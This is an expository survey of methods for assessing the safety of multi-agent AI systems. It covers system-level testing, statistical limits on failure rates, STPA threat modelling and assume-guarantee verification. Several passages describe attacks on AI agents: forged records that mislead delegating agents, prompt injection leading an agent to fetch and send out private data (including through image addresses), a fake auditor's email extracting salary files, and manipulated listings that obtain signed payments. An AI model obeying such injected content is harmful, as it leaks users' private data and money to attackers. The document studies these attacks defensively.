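The paper describes eleven cases in which attacks or ordinary requests caused problems. It also describes several attacks that failed, such as an attempt to get help forging an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate failure rates, because a single counterexample is enough to show that a vulnerability exists.

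However, testers might have found some of these failures without the assembled system. They could have connected Jarvis to a simulated mailbox and asked for the information in both ways. Ash's failure depended more on the combination, since it required a missing tool, a persistent stranger and permission to alter the email setup, but it still required only one agent.

### Strong and weak agents, alone and together

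In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) used a comparison to show what assembly adds. They tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a strong model can delegate work to a sub-agent running on a cheaper model. The systems had to search a store of files to answer questions about 180 made-up facts.

The researchers added forged records to the store but left the true record of each fact in place. A careful reader could notice that the forgeries were older than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. A run counted as a failure if the system gave the forged answer to a question it answered correctly without the forgery. The table shows the failures out of 180.

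| System and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with cheaper sub-agent | Strong model with equally strong sub-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, an archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, an archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Testing only the strong model would have missed the problem almost completely. Delegation alone did little harm, since the systems rarely failed when the sub-agent was as strong as the model delegating to it.

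The paper's subtitle describes a break that appears only in a multi-agent system, but the cheaper models also failed alone, so this isn't an interaction-only vulnerability. If a tester had run both models separately and assumed the system would do as badly as the worse one, they would have predicted 22, 136 and 58 failures. Each prediction would have been too high, but the tester would have had a clear warning.

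The system-level test still provided information that the separate tests didn't. With five forged documents, Claude Code failed about half as often as its cheaper model did alone, so it was safer than its weakest agent. The separate tests also poorly predicted which questions Claude Code would fail. With the archivist's note, only 5 of its 20 failures were on questions that the cheaper model had failed alone. Some of this mismatch is random variation, because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

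Wang and Mannby ran all four comparisons only for these three rows. Other forgeries fooled the strong models directly. Codex's strong model, working alone, failed on 172 of 180 questions when given a notice that claimed to correct the true record, so delegation could hardly make the result worse. The researchers made the strong models delegate, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where a single search was enough to check a claim.

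Other comparisons also found more failures in assembled systems. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that attacks on the same models succeeded more often inside multi-agent frameworks, and calls this a fundamental flaw of such systems. That claim is too general, because some of the arrangements Hagag and colleagues tested were safer than a single agent. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also found more violations with several agents, but its rules on information sharing and communication apply only to multi-agent systems, so violations of those rules can't be compared with single-agent results.

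Interaction can also make a system safer than its parts appear. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an AI system with a mediocre score on laboratory safety can still be useful as a second check, because it may notice hazards that people overlook when they are tired or used to them. Testing the AI alone can't measure this benefit, which depends on the person and the AI making different mistakes.

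### How many combinations to test

A system-level test applies to the configuration that the testers assembled, and there may be many others. If three components can each be off or on, there are $2^3 = 8$ configurations. Testers can cover every pair of settings with only four of them:

| Test | Component A | Component B | Component C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | on | on | off |
| 2 | on | off | on |
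| 3 | off | on | on |
| 4 | off | off | off |

The table includes all four combinations of settings for any two components. But no test turns on all three components, so the tests miss a failure that needs all three. Zhang and colleagues' experiment had failures like this, in which triples of updates failed although every pair was safe.

Such a set of tests is called a *covering array*. Stronger arrays cover every combination of three or more settings. Kuhn and colleagues, who developed the method at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of three settings for ten on/off options. Testing all configurations would take 1,024 tests.

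The reduction in tests grows with the size of the system. With 34 switches, there are $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, configurations. Kuhn reports in *Combinatorial Testing* that an array of 33 tests covers every combination of settings for any three switches, and an array of 85 covers every combination for any four. So few tests are enough because each one sets all 34 switches, which covers one combination of settings for each of the 5,984 groups of three.

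Covering arrays work well if failures depend on only a few conditions. In the systems Kuhn and colleagues studied, no failure needed more than six. Testing only pairs of conditions is risky, and they estimate that it may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

AI agents make the method harder to apply. A prompt can be worded in too many ways to test them all, so testers have to choose a few versions, and the array covers only those. Testers also need to know the right result for each test, and a violation like Bob's is harder to recognise than a crash.

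Testers often use another language model to judge the results. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend checking the judge against human reviewers, and doing so again whenever the system changes meaningfully or the testers replace the judge.

Random responses also increase the number of runs needed. A covering array includes each combination at least once, which is enough if a dangerous combination always fails. If it fails on only 10% of runs, a single run misses it 90% of the time, and testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Running each of the 33 tests for the 34 switches 29 times would take 957 runs.

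### What a clean result means

Suppose that testers run one configuration 300 times and nothing goes wrong. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

If the failure rate were higher than 1%, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For $n$ clean runs, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

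The limit applies only to the configuration and the mix of inputs in the test. In another experiment, Wang and Mannby simulated a chain in which one agent read a source and reported to a second agent, which gave the final answer without seeing the source. When the first agent was honest, the second gave no wrong answers in 780 runs. From this they calculate an upper limit of 0.47% on the error rate, slightly above $3/n$ because they use a two-sided interval. That limit did not cover runs in which an attacker misled the first agent, and in those the second agent was wrong 95% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

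A limit of 1% may also be too high. A system that handles 10,000 tasks a day could fail 100 times a day without exceeding it. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Wang and Mannby's file searches cost about 28 cents each, so testing one configuration that many times would cost about $8,000.

The runs also have to be independent. Rewording one request 300 times provides much less information than making 300 different requests. If the agents keep their memory from one run to the next, an early run can affect all the later ones.

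### From the sandbox to real use

Even a large and varied test may not predict what happens in deployment. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues treat this as a question of *validity*, meaning whether a test measures what it should and supports the conclusions people draw from it. They distinguish five kinds:

| Kind of validity | What testers should ask |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Do the tests cover all the relevant cases? |
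| Criterion | Do the scores predict real outcomes? |
| Construct | Does the measure capture what matters? |
| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on the test and it is wrong? |

Counting how often agents express agreement is a poor way to measure coordination, because agents can agree and still take conflicting actions.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages: simplified simulations, a realistic sandbox, a limited pilot in the real world, and full deployment with monitoring. A failure can do more harm at each successive stage, so testers should investigate any unexpected result before moving on. However, the extra human supervision during a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

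Even a detailed simulation that resembles a real workplace may not match the one where the agents will work. The 2025 report suggests multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for simulations that testers trust less. This doesn't work when the simulation finds no failures, since zero times any factor is zero. Testers could instead multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. A factor of five would raise the limit after 300 clean runs from 1% to 5%, but the choice of five would still be a judgement.

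The 2026 report describes a wide gap between what evaluators test and what happens in deployment. Reid and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the amount of testing required, because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents and each starting point needs repeated runs. Existing methods therefore rely on simplified simulations. Testers may also find it hard to decide where the system ends, since agents change their surroundings and then respond to those changes.

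### Interactions that stay dormant

A dangerous combination can stay inactive throughout a test, as the two updates in the Bob example would if Bob never asked to use the account. Running additional ordinary tasks is an inefficient way to find such failures. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions instead. But a red team can try only a small fraction of the possible attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and that finding them is particularly difficult when several agents are involved.

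A red team's failure to find anything is also hard to quantify. Red teams choose their inputs deliberately, so 300 unsuccessful attacks don't put a 1% upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The attacks may have failed because the system is secure, or because the attackers lacked time or skill.

### Components that change or belong to someone else

Test results can become outdated quickly. The 2025 report advises testers to treat an agent with a reworded prompt or an extra tool as a different agent, because small changes can alter how a group behaves. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could edit their own instructions, and the researchers upgraded the software that ran them during the study. A failure from the first week might therefore not have occurred in the second, and a defence that worked at first might have stopped working.

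When agents belong to different organisations, it may be impossible for any one organisation to assemble the whole system. A company usually can't put a supplier's agent in its own sandbox or inspect how it works. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest that such a company simulate a range of plausible partners, perhaps using copies of its own agent. But this still tests the company's agent in isolation, with simulated partners in place of the real ones.

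Copies of one agent are especially poor substitutes for agents with different goals. *Worse Together* (2026) studies teams in which each user has a separate agent. It points out that these agents may represent people with competing interests, and reports that the agents' interactions can make the group's results worse.

Reid and colleagues prefer joint tests, in which every organisation enters its real agent into a shared sandbox. The organisations could make these tests a condition of taking part. On the open internet, however, an agent may interact with agents that nobody knew about during testing.

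### Tracing a failure to its cause

A system-level test can reveal a failure without showing what to fix. The 2026 report gives three reasons. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but too complicated for anyone to find the decisive step, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two. When several organisations are involved, each usually has only its own part of the record, so Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

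Yang and colleagues found that the execution records in multi-agent evaluations rarely support a causal diagnosis. Wang and Mannby's results for Claude Code with five forged documents illustrate the difficulty. The sub-agent's report mentioned the forgery's missing provenance in 96 of 180 runs, and the strong model gave the forged answer in 21 of those. It did so in 54 of the other 84 runs. Omitting the warning looks like the cause, but it made no clear difference when the archivist's note was present. With the note, the strong model failed in 16 of 125 runs without the warning and 4 of 55 with it.

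Wang and Mannby suggest another explanation, that the strong model may have had fewer chances to check the original record when it delegated. With the five forged documents, it averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it searched the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. They propose testing this explanation by keeping the delegation and either forcing or forbidding one check of the record, but they have not run the experiment.

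Testers can sometimes find a remedy before they understand the cause. In a smaller test with 40 runs per condition, Wang and Mannby reduced the failures from 15 to 3 by adding a verifier that made the sub-agent quote the original record. A verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance.

Isolated tests can help with the diagnosis. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends testing the whole system as well as the separate components. In the Claude Code case, testers could save the sub-agent's reports and give them to the strong model alone, with and without the warning about provenance. If the warning made a large difference, they would know to require it in every report. Otherwise, they could turn to the missing check of the original record.

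## Threat modelling: finding dangerous interactions before running anything

*Threat modelling* looks for dangerous interactions in a system's design, whereas testers of an assembled system have to wait until it exists and then choose which configurations and inputs to try. Analysts list the *assets* worth protecting, such as private files or money, and the flows of data and commands between components. They mark the *trust boundaries*, where something passes from one party's control to another's. Then they ask how steps that the design permits could combine to cause harm. They can do this without running anything, using a plan of the connections and a rough description of each component.

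Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on signed *mandates*, which record what the user has authorised. The signature reveals any later change to a mandate, but the product listings and messages that an agent reads before signing have no such protection. An attacker who manipulates them can get a valid signature on a purchase the user never wanted. The component that checks signatures would pass its tests and still accept the purchase, because the signature is genuine.

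This finding also helps anyone who tests the shopping agent in isolation. The most useful inputs are misleading listings and messages, which testers might not try if they thought of the protocol mainly as a signature scheme.

### Starting from losses instead of broken parts

Two older methods of safety analysis concentrate on failures. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through the components one at a time and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, analysts also start from an accident, but they look for inadequate control of the system, whether or not any component has failed.

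*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a problem that rental cars caused on ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. An analyst doing an FMEA of the device would ask what happens if it fails to stop a thief or disables a parked car by mistake. Neither question covers the ferry problem, because the device was working as its makers intended.

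The contrast with fault trees is smaller. A fault tree can include events that aren't failures, so an analyst could draw one in which the device, the stopped engine and the moving ferry together cause the blockage. The smallest sets of events that cause the accident, called minimal cut sets, closely resemble the minimal unsafe sets in Spera's theorem. But the analyst has to think of the ferry first, and a method that prompts people to look for broken parts is unlikely to help them do so.

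### STPA on an assistant that reads email

Suppose a company's payroll manager uses an assistant with four components. An email reader returns every incoming message in full, a file search returns any file the manager is allowed to open, and a sender delivers any text to any address. The fourth component is a language model, which the manager has told to answer routine requests for documents, including requests from auditors. Someone emails the manager, claims to be the company's new auditor and asks for the salary list. Every component works as specified, and the model finds the file and sends it.

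STPA has four steps. Analysts begin with the *losses* that the people affected want to avoid. Here, one loss is that salary data reaches someone who isn't entitled to it, and another is that people with legitimate requests don't get their documents in time. The analysts then identify *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the first loss, the hazard is that an outgoing message contains private information its recipient isn't allowed to see. This is a hazard even if the recipient deletes the message unread. Leveson and Thomas warn against hazards that name a component, such as "the file search fails", because they make it easy to overlook less obvious causes. Reversing the hazard gives the *constraint* that outgoing messages must not contain private information their recipients aren't allowed to see.

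Next, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The manager controls the model through instructions, and the model controls the search through queries and the sender through messages. The payroll assistant's diagram shows two gaps. The sender returns only a delivery receipt, so the model gets no information about whether a recipient is entitled to a file. The manager sees a message only after it has been sent.

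The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. As Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains, analysts consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the command to send a message, they might write:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The model doesn't send the real auditor a document before a legal deadline |
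| Given | The model sends the salary list to someone who may not see it |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The model sends the list before the manager has confirmed who the auditor is |
| Given for the wrong duration | The model keeps sending monthly updates after the audit has ended |

The first row concerns late documents, so an assistant that never sent anything would avoid the leak but not the other loss.

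Finally, the analysts write *causal scenarios* that explain why each unsafe action might happen. Many involve the controller's *process model*, the information it holds about the situation. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander. Vibration from unfolding the legs produced a false touchdown signal, so the computer registered a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

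In the payroll case, the model treats the email's writer as an auditor because the writer claims to be one, and the email reader correctly passes on that claim. In another scenario, which needs no attacker, a colleague asks for the salary list in a conversation that also includes a supplier, and the model replies to everyone.

Both scenarios suggest requiring a separate check that compares every recipient with the list of people who may open the file. Leveson and Thomas note that scenarios can also become test cases. A tester could connect the model to a fake file store and a fake sender, then give it the supposed auditor's email and the conversation with the supplier. These would test the model in isolation, but the tester would have little reason to choose those inputs without looking at the whole design.

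Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply adapted STPA steps to a similar agent, which resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the coworkers involved, but the email reveals the appointment. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from what the user and the coworkers value: the emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone about a change. The second requirement rules out blocking all emails once the agent has read the calendar, which would stop the leak but also the notifications.

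### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Many people who connect tools to an agent will never carry out an STPA. As a rule of thumb, Willison (2025) advises them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* not to give an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. With all three, a prompt injection hidden in the untrusted content can make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. The three capabilities form a minimal unsafe set for this kind of theft, since removing any one prevents it.

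The rule applies to capabilities, so counting tools can be misleading. The payroll assistant still has access to private data after its file search is removed, because the inbox is private too. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages. An assistant that can read and send email therefore has all three capabilities without any other tool. It is also easy to overlook that an agent can leak data in the address of an image it loads from the web or a link it shows the user.

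Some dangerous agents don't have all three capabilities. The calendar agent leaked private information without any untrusted content, and an agent that deletes files on an attacker's instructions needs no way to send information out. The rule also flags agents that would rarely leak in practice, because it doesn't account for filters or the model's own resistance. Willison defends this strictness by arguing that a filter that catches 95% of attacks is not good enough for security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need only 14 attempts for a better than even chance of success.

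### Tracing an attack from start to harm

Willison's rule identifies a dangerous combination but not the route an attack would take through the system. The survey by Yang and colleagues provides a framework for tracing that route, in which the analyst records where the attacker starts, which *interfaces* the attack crosses, and what harm it does. An attacker may be an outsider who controls some content, an authorised user, one of the agents, or someone who controls shared infrastructure such as a message router. The six interfaces include letting inputs into the system, passing messages between agents, saving information for later and using authority to act. The seven kinds of harm include leaks between agents and loss of service.

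The framework covers systems with at least two separate participants, so suppose the company splits the payroll assistant into a reading agent and a sending agent. The analyst can then trace the false request:

| Stage | What happens | Why the design permits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's position | An outsider emails the manager | Anyone may send an email |
| Entry | The reading agent opens the email | Its job is to read the inbox |
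| Message between agents | It reports that the auditor needs the salary list | Its job is to pass on requests |
| Use of authority | The sending agent emails the list | It may act on the reading agent's reports |
| Harm | The outsider has used the company's authority to obtain private data | Nothing in the design checks the whole route |

Yang and colleagues trace a published attack in the same way. In that attack, outside content passes through trusted agents and reaches one that can run code or send email. They point out that each step may look valid, and that the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the request's origin and the authority behind it. In the payroll example, the reading agent drops the request's origin when it summarises the email. Testers could therefore check separately whether the reading agent's reports include the origin, and whether the sending agent, when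 given the origin, refuses to send private files to outsiders.

Tracing also helps to judge a defence. A filter on messages between the two agents might catch the false request, but would miss it if the reading agent instead saved the request in shared notes that the sending agent consults the next day. Yang and colleagues therefore require a defence to interrupt the harm itself, because blocking one message doesn't help if another route remains open.

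They built the framework from published attacks, so it is probably better at finding variations on those attacks than at finding new kinds. They also found little direct research on two of the eight recurring attack routes they describe: steering agents away from their goals and interfering with resources that the agents share.

### How many hazards the methods find

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Two published comparisons had more mixed results.

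Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Of the 30 different hazards identified, 13 were found by both methods, 8 only by FMEA and 9 only by STPA. The researchers concluded that the two methods give similar results. The exact counts depend partly on how finely each analyst divided the hazards, since some from STPA corresponded to two from FMEA.

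The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA found 13 of STPA's 22 hazards, or 59%. If it found the same share of all the hazards in the system, its 21 would be 59% of the total, which gives

$$\frac{21 \times 22}{13} \approx 36.$$

This suggests that both analyses missed about six hazards. The true number may well be higher, because the calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but both methods probably found the obvious ones.

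In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group listed software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different analysis method for each.

| Method | Average share of requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
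| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The three shares in the first column add up to 100%, probably because the total was the three lists added together, with a requirement counted twice when two groups found it. The only other explanation is that no two groups ever found the same requirement, which is unlikely. The column therefore shows that groups using STPA reported more requirements than the others, but probably not how many they missed. The second column doesn't have this problem, and STPA's lead over FMEA is smaller there.

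The differences in effectiveness and time were statistically significant, but each average comes from only three group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis. STPA was also the slowest method, contrary to the claim that it costs less. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine learning, also describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. A trial at Google was more encouraging about cost. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this was judged in hindsight.

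Neither comparison involved language models, and both totals include faults in single components as well as failures of interaction. Applications to AI systems report what they found but have no complete list to compare it with. Mylius started from 18 hazards for an AI agent inside a company and identified causes that an earlier outline of the safety argument had not made explicit. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works through a hazard that arises when an AI model's capabilities outgrow the safeguards around it, which can happen even if neither the model nor the safeguards are faulty.

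The payment study has the most detailed results. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. They tested the catalogue's coverage by comparing its threats with those found by STRIDE-GPT, a separate threat-modelling method. Such a comparison can reveal gaps but can't prove the catalogue is complete, because both methods could miss the same threats.

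### Analysts, missing channels and untested findings

The results of threat modelling depend on who does it. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, one author carried out the FMEA and another the STPA, so some of the differences in results may come from the people rather than the methods. This is a reason to use several analysts and more than one method. The combined list had 30 hazards, compared with 21 or 22 from either analysis alone. Nuclear engineers have reached a similar view. Clark (2019) reports that research for the Electric Power Research Institute found no single method adequate for digital control systems, and that Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining STPA with fault trees.

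Language models could reduce the work needed for additional analyses, and Mylius argues that STPA suits them because it divides the work into small, well-defined tasks. But they also introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released before its errors are resolved.

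A more serious objection is that analysts can only consider channels they know about. If they didn't know that the two valve controllers share a hidden bit, they would draw them as unconnected and see no reason to compare the safe design with the unsafe one. Every threat model also rests on assumptions. Aviv and colleagues, for example, assume that no language model runs the screen where users approve payments, so their catalogue may not cover a product in which one does.

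Writing the model down makes such gaps easier to find, because people who know different parts of the system can correct it. Operators can also compare the diagram with records of what the components exchange during a trial, although this won't reveal a channel that nothing has used yet. The analysis needs repeating when the design changes. Aviv and colleagues distinguish five ways of deploying the payment protocol, counting one as separate only if it added at least one threat. A company that analysed one arrangement and then adopted another could therefore miss a threat.

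Another objection is that a threat identified on paper may never work in practice. Aviv and colleagues tested their eight high-risk threats by building a test system, since no complete public deployment existed, and demonstrating five attacks that together covered all eight. This shows that those threats are feasible, at least on a system the researchers built themselves, but it doesn't show how many of the lower-rated threats would work.

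Developers don't always need to wait for such a demonstration. The payroll company could restrict salary files to approved recipients without first measuring how often a false auditor would deceive its model. If the fix were expensive or made the assistant much less useful, testing first would be worth the effort.

Software can also check whether a design allows a suspected leak. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for formal models. Alloy's analyser searched sequences of permitted steps up to a fixed length and quickly found some in which private data reached an outside email. The researchers could therefore tell, without running the agent, that its design allowed the leak, but not how often a real language model would cause it.

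## Formal analysis: deriving a guarantee for the whole from contracts on the parts

Doshi and colleagues searched a model of their whole calendar agent for leaks. Such searches soon become impractical as systems grow, because each new component multiplies the number of possible states. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, analysts instead prove properties of each component separately and then combine the proofs. Each component has a *contract*, which specifies what it assumes about its environment and what it guarantees in return. The ioco theorem needs specifications that cover every input, whereas a contract can ignore inputs that its assumption excludes. Analysts must then show that the neighbouring components never send those inputs.

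### The basic rule

Suppose an AI agent, the planner, buys office supplies with a budget of €100. It asks a price tool what each item costs, and buys the item only if the total of the reported prices stays at or below €100. The owner wants a property $P$, that actual spending never exceeds €100. The planner can't guarantee $P$ alone, because the tool might report prices that are too low, but it can under the assumption $A$ that the tool never reports less than the shop will charge.

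*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes such a claim as $\langle A \rangle M \langle P \rangle$, meaning that any system which contains the component $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. With the planner as $M_1$ and the price tool as $M_2$, the basic rule is

$$\frac{\langle A \rangle M_1 \langle P \rangle \qquad \langle \textit{true} \rangle M_2 \langle A \rangle}{\langle \textit{true} \rangle M_1 \parallel M_2 \langle P \rangle}.$$

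The two claims above the line imply the one below it, and *true* means that nothing is assumed. The first claim holds because actual spending is at most the total of the reported prices, which is at most €100. Analysts establish the second by examining only the tool.

If the tool reports €40 for paper, €35 for ink and €30 for a lamp, the planner buys the paper and ink for €75 but not the lamp, which would bring the total to €105. If those prices omit a delivery charge of €15 per item, the shop charges €55 for the paper and €50 for the ink, and the planner spends €105 even though it followed its rule. Analysts who tried to prove that the tool satisfies $A$ would discover the missing charge without connecting the tool to the planner.

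*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the rule by contradiction. Suppose the joined system could violate $P$ in some run. The tool's part of that run would be behavior the tool can produce, so it would satisfy $A$. The planner would then have violated $P$ in an environment that satisfies $A$, which the first claim rules out. The paper also proves that a suitable assumption exists whenever the joined system satisfies $P$, since a complete description of $M_2$ is one. Using that description saves no work, because checking $M_1$ against it amounts to checking the whole system.

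The practical difficulty is finding a simpler assumption that is still strong enough. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012) says the method's main challenge is to find a small one automatically. According to *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017), a review, people traditionally wrote the assumptions by hand, which severely limited the method's use. An assumption can also allow for some error. If the tool may report prices up to 5% too low, a limit of €95 on reported prices keeps actual spending to at most $95/0.95 = 100$ euros.

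In the Bob example, a contract for the prompt could guarantee that nobody uses an account without permission, assuming that every group member may use every account in the memory. That assumption is false after both updates. Spera distinguishes capability failures from the failures that assume-guarantee reasoning addresses, because no component violates its guarantee in a capability failure. But checking this contract's assumption would reveal such a failure. The analysis misses it only if nobody wrote the assumption down.

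For some properties, analysts need only check that the interfaces match. Barbanera, de'Liguoro and Hennicker (2018), in *Global Types for Open Systems*, describe a system that receives a text, tries to deliver it a limited number of times, and replies "ok" or "fail". A second system sends texts and waits for those replies. Each system has a stand-in for the partner it expects. Barbanera and colleagues prove that developers can replace the stand-ins with a connection between the real systems if the stand-ins mirror each other exactly and never face a choice between sending and receiving. Then, if neither system could get stuck, leave a message unread or receive one it can't handle when running with its stand-in, the joined system can't either. The theorem doesn't cover what the texts say, so one system could still send the other a harmful instruction.

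### When two components rely on each other

The basic rule requires the price tool to satisfy $A$ unconditionally. But suppose the shop adds a penalty to any order from an account that has already gone over €100, and the tool doesn't include penalties in its prices. The tool's prices are then right only if the planner has stayed within its limit, and the planner stays within its limit only if the prices are right.

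Analysts can avoid circular reasoning here by going through the orders one at a time. Before the first order, the planner has spent nothing, so the first price is right. The first order therefore keeps spending within the limit, which makes the second price right, and so on. Each guarantee depends only on earlier events, and the starting point depends on neither component.

The argument fails if each guarantee depends on what the other component does at the same moment or later. Suppose each of two agents guarantees that its report on a file is true if the other's simultaneous report is true. Both can report that a dangerous file is safe without breaking their contracts, because each contract's assumption is false. Two agents that each promise to approve a payment once the other has approved it can likewise wait forever.

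Researchers have proved versions of these rules for components that make random choices. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends a basic rule and a circular rule to components whose probabilities are modeled as unknown parameters.

### Calculating what a group of components can do

Spera's framework needs less information than a full set of contracts, only a list of each component's capabilities and the rules that connect them. A simplified version of the payroll assistant has five capabilities:

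- $e$: read email from outsiders
- $s$: search private files
- $m$: send messages to anyone
- $r$: retrieve a private file at an outsider's request
- $f$: send a private file to an outsider, which the specification forbids

There are two rules. $e$ and $s$ together yield $r$, and $r$ and $m$ together yield $f$.

Spera's algorithm keeps a counter for each rule, which starts at the number of preconditions. It puts the starting capabilities in a queue and processes them one by one, lowering the counter of every rule that needs the current capability. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's result to the queue. Starting from $e$, $s$ and $m$, it proceeds as follows:

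| Capability processed | Counter for the rule that yields r | Counter for the rule that yields f | Added to the queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 2 | 2 | e, s, m |
| e | 1 | 2 | |
| s | 0 | 2 | r |
| m | 0 | 1 | |
| r | 0 | 0 | f |
| f | 0 | 0 | |

The queue is now empty, and the system can reach the forbidden $f$. Each capability enters the queue at most once, and each counter falls at most once per precondition, so the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the lists.

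The minimal unsafe sets here are $\{e, s, m\}$, $\{r, m\}$ and $\{f\}$. Spera proves that a group of individually safe components is unsafe exactly when their joint capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. If three agents each have a different one of $e$, $s$ and $m$, every pair is safe, but all three together are not. An agent that has only $e$ can safely gain $s$ or $m$, but not both, so a list of safe additions may be wrong after the first addition.

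An analyst can efficiently check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set by running the algorithm once on the whole set, to confirm that it is unsafe, and once with each member left out, to confirm that the rest are safe. For a set of 20 capabilities, this takes 21 runs. Spera states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. But Spera's proof starts from another problem, checking whether a set is a minimal transversal, which can be solved efficiently for the same reason.

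Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard because there can be so many. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs 30 intermediate capabilities, and a system can get each of them from either of two starting capabilities. Choosing one from each pair gives $2^{30}$, or about a billion, minimal unsafe sets. Even finding the smallest one is NP-hard in general. Spera suggests compiling the full list once and then checking each new group against it. But for a known group, a single run of the algorithm gives the same answer without the list.

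The algorithm can find unexpected consequences of the rules it is given, but it can't discover new rules. If nobody realises that the message tool can reach outside addresses, the rule that yields $f$ will be missing, and the algorithm will report that the assistant is safe. The framework also can't treat a safeguard as a capability, because adding a capability never makes an unsafe set safe. To represent a check on recipients, the analyst has to change the rule for sending files.

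Spera's figure of 42.6% for tool-use traces with joint preconditions combines 47.4% in one benchmark, ToolBench, with 36.5% in another, TaskBench. In ToolBench, an automated rule inferred the dependencies. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 traces mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show how often the rule was right. Spera acknowledges that the rule may count too many dependencies or too few, and planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks. The ToolBench traces also came from tasks that use several tools, so the share is probably lower among simpler tasks. Spera works for Minerva CQ and has filed a provisional patent on the method, and so has a commercial interest in showing that it is needed.

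### Neural networks in a control loop

Nobody can write a formula for which camera images show an obstacle 40 metres away, so nobody can completely specify a neural network that judges distances. Its contract can instead limit the error in its output. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that the perception component guarantee a bounded error, that the planning component guarantee safe behaviour if the error stays within some bound, and that analysts check whether the first bound is tight enough for the second.

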